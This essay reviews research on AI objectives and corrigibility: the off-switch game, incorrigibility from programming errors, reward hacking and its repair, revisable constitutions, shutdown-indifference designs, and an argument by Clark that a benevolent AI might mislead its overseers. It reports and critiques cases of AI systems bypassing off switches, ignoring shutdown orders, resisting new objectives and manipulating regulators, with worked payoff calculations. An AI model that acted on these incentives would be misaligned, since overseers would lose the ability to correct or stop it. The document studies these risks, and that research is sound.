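If the company designed the coach with only office workers in mind, "the designer wants steps" and "the designer wants health" explain the choice of reward equally well. But they lead to different advice for the runner with a stress fracture. Suppose recommending a run scores 10 if the designer wants steps and −8 if the designer wants health, while recommending rest scores 0 if the designer wants steps and 1 if the designer wants health. The run has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, but a cautious system that compares worst cases will recommend rest.

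Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that planning cautiously in this way can reduce side effects and reward hacking in new environments. But the method needs a prior over the possible true rewards, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on it, requires one that the system can feasibly update.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. In the game, the robot can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or defer, which means announcing its plan and letting a person decide whether to allow it.

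Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly informed person would allow the plan only if it was good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. The second row of the table shows what happens when the robot becomes more confident:

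| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfectly informed person | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

Deferring is valuable because the person's decision depends on whether the plan is good. At 60% confidence, the fallible person allows the plan 58% of the time. If lightning instead cut the power 42% of the time, whether or not the plan was good, waiting would be worth 0.58 × (−2) = −1.16, which is worse than switching off.

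Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never gains by bypassing a perfectly rational person who knows what the plan is worth to her. If the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad, deferring to her is strictly best, however confident the robot is. This no longer holds if the person can make mistakes. At 99% confidence, the robot in the example acts without permission, because the expected value of acting is 9.7 and that of deferring is 8.89.

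The example assumes that people err equally often on good and bad plans, but in the paper's model they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who wrongly blocked the +10 plan 10% of the time would wrongly allow the −20 plan only about 1% of the time. Deferring to her would still be worth only 8.91, because nearly all the lost value comes from good plans that she blocks.

Developers could keep the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

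### When the system has learned enough

A system that starts at 60% confidence and keeps learning may well reach 99%. In the example, the robot stops deferring to the person who errs 10% of the time once its confidence passes about 95%. For someone who errs 1% of the time, the threshold is about 99.5%. Uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer only while it expects to learn from people. After that, it will treat their objections as mistakes, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference.

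One reply is that they may really be mistakes. If the 99% is accurate, deferring leaves the person 0.81 points worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) generalises the point to any robot that infers from an imperfect person's orders what she wants, then acts on its best estimate. Provided its model is right, such a robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether ignoring a shutdown command in such cases is desirable or a flaw.

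The reply depends on the robot's confidence being justified. If the robot is 99% sure that its plans are good but only 60% of them are, it will act and lose 2 points on average, when deferring would have gained 4.6. An off switch exists largely for such cases, but the overconfident robot has the same incentive to bypass it as a robot whose confidence is justified.

Yudkowsky also worries that the system may be learning the wrong target. Suppose developers define human values as whatever human brains most strongly seek. An early version knows little about brains, so it takes notice when someone shouts "stop". A later version studies brains in detail and concludes that giving everyone heroin best satisfies the definition. Shouting now gives it no new information. The system has learned its target correctly, but the target was wrong from the start, and the system's early uncertainty had kept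 this error from causing harm.

Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't solve this. If no evidence can change the system's view of what people want, shouting "stop" can't change it either. A system could instead avoid anything that might be bad, but it might then never act, and developers would be tempted to exempt cases that looked safe.

### When the prior leaves out the right answer

Someone also has to decide which possible objectives the system considers. Under Bayes' rule, an objective with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the person does.

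Suppose the coach considers only two possibilities, that the man wants more steps or that he wants to lose weight, and at first treats them as equally likely. In fact he wants to walk without pain. He tells the coach to stop nagging him. The coach expects someone who wants steps to complain like this 5% of the time, and someone who wants to lose weight to do so 10% of the time. After one complaint, weight loss is twice as likely as steps. After ten it is 1,024 times as likely, so the coach, now 99.9% sure that the man wants to lose weight, keeps him walking and starts criticising his lunches.

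The runner's complaints have made the coach nearly certain of the wrong objective. Its prior contained only two objectives, which stood in for everything he might want. Both explained his behaviour poorly, and the coach settled on the one that fit slightly better. That objective is still a proxy, so maximising it can fail in the usual ways. Inverse reward design has the same weakness. If the coach's list contains only steps, distance and calories burned, every item favours sending the injured runner out for a run, so a cautious planner would detect no risk.

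Milli and colleagues simulated people whose preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots that considered only some of these features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots that also considered irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but eventually did as well as possible. Developers should therefore err towards including too many features.

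A system can also check whether any of its hypotheses fit. Neither of the coach's two hypotheses gives ten complaints in a row a probability above one in ten billion, which is a strong sign that both are wrong. In a test that Milli and colleagues propose, the robot obeys its first ten orders whatever its model recommends, then calculates how often the model would have chosen the same actions. If the match is poor, the robot keeps obeying. This improved results when the model was missing features and did not worsen them when it wasn't.

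*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this test would miss. A robot's software treats two actions as the same, and the robot always performs the worse one. During the trial period, its owner keeps ordering the better one. The robot appears to predict her orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then performs the worse action forever, even if the better action was to shut down.

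In Carey's main example, a robot is appropriately uncertain about what a person wants, but there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus should be. The true value of a risky action is either 2 or −50, depending on the person's wishes, and each is equally likely. A robot with the error calculates 2 or 54 instead. Both are higher than the value of shutting down, which is 0, so the robot ignores an order to shut down whatever it learns about the person. This loses 50 points in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 points the robot can gain at best.

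If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown order, a cautious owner can expect to gain 0.9 points. But the hard-wiring fails if the robot can avoid the situations where the switch works. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

A defender of assistance games could say that the robot should have been uncertain about the sign too. That would fix this example, and similar uncertainty would fix any other error that somebody has thought of. But no system can feasibly reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. Developers will have to take shortcuts, and Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where one of those shortcuts is wrong.

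### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the robot should sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

In their File Deletion Game, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

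| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The overall average is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The four outcomes are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75.

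This is at most a mild rebellion, because the person shares the payoff and would approve of the rule in advance, and the worst result of acting alone is that some files remain. But a powerful system may know a great deal that its overseers don't, so when it acts without asking, they may be unable to tell whether it is following a rule they would have approved.

If the assistant can report everything it has observed, at least one of the best strategies has it always defer, and the average payoff in this game rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues construct other games in which allowing slightly more messages makes the assistant defer less. Giving the person more information can have the same effect. In a version with three operating systems, telling her exactly which one she has raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the gain comes from the assistant acting alone in a case where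 it used to ask.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game system will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. One is that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Another is that the system has access to what the person has observed, which it lacks in the File Deletion Game. Instead of relying on uncertainty, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives deference its own term in the system's objective, so that waiting scores higher than acting alone. An assistant built this way would always ask before deleting files. It would lose 0.75 points on average by asking if it couldn't tell the person which code it had, and nothing if it could.

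When a system serves more than one person, people may also gain by misrepresenting what they want. If a household robot adds up everyone's preferences, someone who mildly prefers a warm house can pretend to be freezing. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines a game in which people show their preferences by making choices that affect them. To mislead the system, they have to make choices that are worse for themselves, which reduces the incentive to do so.

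### Systems that may not value information

The case for deferring rests on the general result that a system that maximises expected value never does worse, on average, by looking at free and relevant evidence before it chooses. Neth (2025) objects in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI system might not value learning in this way, and that even one that does might not learn our actual preferences.

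A system that judged every option by its worst outcome would illustrate the first objection. In the off-switch game at 60% confidence, it would turn itself off instead of consulting the fallible person, because she might allow the −20 plan, and so it would be useless rather than dangerous. But under inverse reward design, a system should also be cautious about bad outcomes, so a developer can't assume that a system built on one of these ideas will behave as expected under the other.

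The second objection is harder to answer, because the coach valued learning and still misread ten complaints. A person's answers may also reflect how the system phrased its question, or preferences that the system has already changed. Neth's argument means that uncertainty alone can't guarantee that a system will let itself be switched off, though it doesn't show that uncertain systems will usually resist.

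### What researchers have built

In the first experiments, which were small, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) simulated a person steering a robot around a grid before the robot had to steer itself. They tried 500 random sets of preferences for each version of the task. When the person only tried to score well, they went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The robot performed significantly better after demonstrations in which the person was also teaching and visited other good spots on the way.

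According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most later assistance games still had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its own environment has about 10^400 possible goals. Identifying one would take about 1,330 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, so the assistant has to infer most of the goal from what the person does. This answers the complaint that assistance games work only with a handful of goals, but goals can still be missing, because even 10^400 ways to complete one kind of task may include none that account for the person's sore knee.

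*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a person and an assistant learn near-optimal strategies over repeated rounds, but the person has to follow one of the algorithms too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that nobody can program the human player, although people might learn to be better teachers.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* takes a more practical approach that requires no prior over objectives. A designer writes a proxy reward, and the researchers train a system on it in simulation. A person then compares complete runs of that system with runs of a safe but mediocre reference policy. From these comparisons, the method learns a correction g:

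repaired reward = proxy reward + g

It then retrains the system on the repaired reward and asks for more comparisons.

In the traffic example, where the system raised average speed by blocking on-ramps, suppose the proxy gives a run with blocked ramps 10 points and a normal run 6, but the person prefers the normal run. Under the standard model of such choices, these scores imply a 1.8% chance of her preferring it. Either raising the normal run to 14 or lowering the blocked one to 2 would change this to 98.2%. The method is biased toward lowering the blocked run's score, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that scores bad behaviour too highly. Where she agrees with the proxy, the method is biased toward leaving the reward unchanged. Both biases weaken over time in case the proxy's errors are of another kind.

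On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method consistently matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons to perform well. That supports the idea that a flawed proxy may need correcting in only a few places. But the comparisons in these experiments came from a formula that picked the run with more true reward, apart from random errors, so neither flattery nor missing information about a run could distort them.

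The repair also begins only after the system has misbehaved and someone has judged the result. That is acceptable in a traffic simulator, where blocked ramps don't delay real drivers. For the woman who keeps asking about someone who is slow to reply, a complete run would be two months of conversations and their consequences, and she would need a second version of the same two months to compare it with.

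## Can the objective stay open to revision after training?

A company that can't write a safe objective in advance could plan to rewrite it later, much as people do with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to what economists call a complete contract, which states what a worker will earn for every action in every situation. People can rarely, if ever, write one. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer won't pay for rotten peas.

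Some of these gaps are oversights, but others are sensible. Thinking through every contingency can take more effort than it saves, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Parties who expect to know more next year may deliberately leave a question open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels in reward design and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

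Incomplete contracts still work because other institutions fill the gaps. Suppose a firm pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it. If she broke it, the firm might charge her or sack her, and she would probably feel bad. A robot given the same reward per box would knock the vase over.

Adding a rule about vases wouldn't help much. If the boxes hold medicine for trauma patients, a broken vase doesn't matter, unless the patients think the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that consult norms outside their own reward, as the woman does. Current chatbots can describe those norms well but don't always act on them. The woman also faces consequences for ignoring the norms, whereas a chatbot's behaviour changes only if somebody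 changes the chatbot.

Contract theory also suggests that some revisions should remove a measure instead of adding one. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to test, so a fixed salary can work better. By the same reasoning, a company might do better to drop thumbs-up ratings from its model's reward than to keep them and hope other signals balance them.

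### Replacing the proxy at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that maximising a fixed, incomplete proxy drives the features it omits to their lowest values, also studied a person who replaces the proxy at regular intervals. Under strong assumptions, the system then reaches the best possible state, even though each proxy mentions only two features. The person chooses them by their sensitivity:

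sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

A feature's sensitivity is the true value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the extra limited resources that increase uses. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive features, and the robot holds everything else constant. Resources therefore move from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

Take the content recommender, where the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100 and a fixed proxy lowered their total from 17 to 14.1. In this example, a feature's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its score, so the lowest score is always the most sensitive. If the robot fully optimises each proxy before the person replaces it, the scores change as follows:

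| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Revenue, well-being | 5.48 | 2 | 6 | 5.48 | 18.95 |
| Engagement quality, diversity | 5.48 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.90 |
| Revenue, engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.95 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The final total is the highest possible, but community well-being ends lower than it began because the designers' true objective in this example gives a point of revenue the same weight as a point of well-being.

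Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a weaker result for robots that can't hold the other features constant. If the proxy names the most sensitive features, and the robot sacrifices other features only when this frees resources for the proxy, small increases in the proxy will increase true value too. But the person has to replace the proxy before the robot has gone far, so the robot must change the world slowly compared with how quickly people react. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to guarantee that nothing gets worse is to switch it off immediately.

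Neth objects that this requires measuring the things that designers used a proxy to avoid measuring. The first proxy in the table includes community well-being, which the designers had left out because it was so hard to measure. Calculating sensitivities also requires measuring true value, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The conference review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper also raised a concern about how far its results apply to current real-world settings. The theorem still shows that an incomplete proxy need not end in disaster if somebody keeps changing it, but it doesn't give a company a usable procedure.

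### Stopping when things get worse

Neth describes a less demanding strategy, in which people only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. They optimise the best proxy they have, stop when true value starts to fall, then look for a better proxy and repeat.

In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, stopping at the peak would capture most of the possible gain for the world that starts at (3, 3). But if the warning comes only after beauty has dropped to 1, true value has already fallen to 5.17, below its starting value of 6.

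Neth acknowledges that the strategy does not guarantee improvement, because true value might fall from the first step. It might also fall for unrelated reasons. If a companion app's users become lonelier during a recession, the company could wrongly blame its latest update, or wrongly blame the recession. Keeping a random tenth of users on the previous version would help separate the update's effects from the recession's. It would not reveal harm to people who use neither version, such as the woman whose brother walked out of her wedding.

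Even a clear warning has to lead to action, as it quickly did for OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update but not for Facebook's reshare boost.

### Written principles instead of a score

Developers can also write down, in ordinary language, the principles they want a model to follow. They use this document, called a constitution or model specification, to train the model and judge its behaviour. In one common method, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. An AI grader then compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that follows the principles better. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, much as RLHF does with human choices.

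These documents can express aims that no existing measure captures. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 asks its Claude models to consider users' long-term flourishing, and treats reliance on the model as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. It also says that Anthropic expects to revise it and that parts may later look mistaken. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance to its Model Spec against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

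This is much closer to the true objective than a count of thumbs-ups. Outsiders can read the principles and argue with them, and a company can correct a bad sentence without inventing a new measure. But nobody can observe whether the woman with the slow correspondent would, on reflection, endorse her reliance. A grader has to guess from the conversation, and training rewards the model for whatever the grader accepts.

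Marklund and colleagues list both a reward derived from a constitution and counts of passed software tests as proxies that a capable system might exploit. Their theorem covers rewards for outcomes, whereas a constitution can also include rules about actions themselves, such as a ban on lying even when a lie would help. That removes some dangerous strategies, but a grader can still fail to recognise a lie.

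Their framework also shows how much the objective depends on the grader. A 30,000-word constitution has roughly 180,000 characters, or 180,000 bits at about one bit per character. The earlier example, with a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching each safe outcome, required at least 2.3 billion bits. If an objective needed that much information, nearly all of it would have to come from the model's own understanding of the words.

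Courts fill gaps in contracts in a similar way, but they work under better conditions. A judge usually hears from two sides with opposing interests, and a higher court can overturn the decision. An AI grader may score millions of answers from a model that is being trained to raise those scores.

AI graders have made mistakes when judging advice in Kumar and colleagues' tests and when monitoring for cheating in Zhong and colleagues' programming tasks. Using several graders from different developers would make errors easier to spot, but graders trained on similar human judgments may all overrate warm, confident prose.

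A written principle also has little effect if nobody checks whether the model follows it, as OpenAI found with sycophancy. Changing the text doesn't change a trained model until the company retrains it, and retraining may not fully replace the old objective. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents kept some preferences from their first objective after training on a second.

### Will the system accept a new objective?

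Revision also requires corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by its legitimate overseers. A system that plans ahead may have a reason to resist all three.

Suppose the walking coach can plan, and the company decides to replace its step target with a sleep target. Users will probably walk less under the new target, so if the coach compares its options by the number of steps that will follow, preventing the change scores higher than allowing it. Having an objective that it would achieve less well after the change gives the coach a reason to resist, even without fear of death or desire for power. Uncertainty about the objective can remove that reason, but only while the coach expects to learn something from being corrected.

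It isn't clear how well this reasoning describes current chatbots, which may not pursue any stable goal across conversations. Some trained models resist modification in experiments designed to provoke resistance, but *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) cites a comparison of 25 leading models that found the behaviour characteristic of this resistance in only five.

Researchers have proposed several designs that would make a system accept being switched off. One adjusts the system's score so that it expects the same total whether or not it is shut down, which leaves it no reason to press or protect the shutdown button. But a system that is exactly indifferent won't give up even a little of its score to make sure that its successors can be switched off. Clark, in a survey of this work, also notes that such a system could have perverse incentives, even to cause someone to press its own button.

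Another design gives the system incomplete preferences, like those of the person deciding whether to emigrate. The system could have no preference between being switched off early and late, but still prefer good work to bad over the same period. It would then have no reason to give anything up to run longer. A third approach makes shutdown the system's goal. Its proponents acknowledge that the system might still protect itself during a temporary shutdown so that nobody can disable it permanently.

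Most of these designs concern shutdown, but a company that wants to improve an objective usually wants the system to keep running with a new one. A coach that is indifferent to shutdown might still mislead the company about how well the step target was working. Safe interruptibility, a property of some learning algorithms, stops repeated interruptions from distorting what the system learns, but doesn't ensure that the system will accept a new goal.

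Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare replacing an AI system's reward to renegotiating a contract, where the old contract determines what each party can demand for agreeing to a new one. A strategic AI system might need an incentive to give up its old reward, so developers should choose the first reward with its replacement in mind.

They also suggest that how willingly a system asks for human input could show how well its goals match ours, because a misaligned system would lose more by letting humans decide. But they recognise that counting requests wouldn't be enough. A system could ask about a hundred decisions on which it already agreed with people and not ask about the one on which it disagreed.

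### Could a benevolent system manage its overseers?

Clark argues that even a system that truly valued human welfare could have a reason to make its overseers less likely to intervene. Killing everyone would defeat its goal, but distracting or misleading a few regulators might harm almost nobody, at least as the goal measured welfare.

Clark compares the expected gain from influencing overseers with that of simply accepting the risk of intervention. Leaving out any loss of the resources people supply, the formula is

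net gain = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is how much it recovers if it does, and c is its cost. Also, p is the chance that the attempt provokes an intervention, d′ is the resulting loss, and d is the expected loss from ordinary interventions.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 points if nobody intervenes. Overseers have a 10% chance of intervening, which would remove 50 points, so the expected loss, d, is 5 points. A campaign to reassure them would use up 0.2 points. It has a 50% chance of recovering 2 points and a 1% chance of provoking a response that removes 60 points instead of the expected 5. The campaign's net gain is 1 − 0.2 − 0.55 = 0.25 points.

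The campaign also harms the overseers, but Clark assumes there are only about 20,000 of them, at AI laboratories and their regulators, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. If the 100 points represent everyone's welfare added together, destroying all of the overseers' welfare would lower the total by only 0.00025 points. That is a thousandth of the gain, so the goal itself provides almost no deterrent.

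The arithmetic is sound, and it identifies a real gap in the idea that a benevolent goal makes oversight unnecessary. But the result depends on Clark's assumption that the system expects no useful corrections, even of its own mistakes. If the system instead expected overseers to prevent mistakes worth 1 point in total, the campaign would lose 0.4 points by suppressing two fifths of their interventions, and it would no longer be worthwhile. Clark accepts that this is the most serious limit on the result, and that nobody has established whether trained systems are that confident in their own competence.

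The campaign also loses 0.3 points if the chance of getting caught rises from 1% to 2%. The calculation counts only the overseers' own loss. If unaccountable power leaves everyone under it worse off, the loss extends to all 8.1 billion people, and Clark concedes that the argument then fails. It still gives reason to be wary of goals that measure welfare narrowly, which are the easiest for developers to write down.

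Clark also gave the premises to eight leading AI models and asked what followed. In most of their answers, six of them derived an incentive to reduce the chance or impact of intervention. This suggests current models can follow the argument when given its assumptions. The test did not measure the models' own goals, and a single unblinded AI model scored the answers.

Clark's distinction between trust and capture is useful whether or not the paper's main argument holds. Overseers may intervene less because they accurately see that a system is reliable (trust) or because the system has distorted their view (capture). Interventions fall in both cases, so a company shouldn't treat the decline as evidence of success without checking the system by some means that the system can't influence.

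### Who gets to change it?

Somebody also has to decide when an objective is wrong and what should replace it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic model by Aghion and Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the ability to put one's choice into effect. A company's safety board might have the formal right to rewrite its chatbot's constitution. But if the board learned about the chatbot's effects only from reports written by the product team or the chatbot, whichever wrote the reports would hold much of the real authority.

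In the economists' model, a manager may sometimes gain by staying uninformed, because an employee who expects fewer interventions has more reason to investigate problems. This result is a poor guide for a system meant to improve people's lives, because its overseers can't recognise failures without information, and users are harmed by the failures they miss.

Members of the public could also help write the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. This constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The model showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

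The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it noticeably less capable. But a bias test doesn't measure whether the model improved anyone's life. The researchers also still had to merge similar statements and decide how much agreement was enough. The participants came from one country, while a chatbot's users may live anywhere. Most importantly, Anthropic kept the power to decide whether to use the result in its products.

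Openness to revision is therefore also a risk, because whoever controls the changes can turn the system to their own ends. A company could weaken a rule against fostering dependence because the rule reduces subscriptions. Zuckerberg reportedly required that repairs to Facebook's ranking not materially lower the interaction score, which shows how an old proxy can limit what replaces it. A government could rewrite a clause about "harmful" political advice to protect itself. In either case, a perfectly corrigible system would comply unless its designers had limited which changes count as legitimate.

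Letting users vote on every change would avoid some of this, but it could bring flattery back, since people tend to rate flattering answers highly. People who have used a chatbot for a year may also judge a proposed change by standards the chatbot helped form. Their vote would be more informative alongside the views of people who have never used it and people who have stopped.

More people could hold the power to stop a system than the power to give it a new objective. Stopping it usually leaves people free to reconsider, while a bad new objective can do harm immediately. Yudkowsky similarly proposed requiring much stronger agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Clark finds that spreading the veto among more of the people a system serves makes capturing it less attractive, since more of them would have to be misled.

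Giving too many people a veto would cause frequent accidental stops. If each of 200 people mistakenly halted a service once in 1,000 days, independently of the others, someone would halt it on about 18% of days. Requiring five of them to agree would nearly eliminate accidental stops, but one person who noticed a rare harm would then have to persuade four others. Stopping the service also harms people who depend on it, as those who mourned GPT-4o might point out. The company could keep the last well-tested version running while it investigated, unless that version was the source of the harm.
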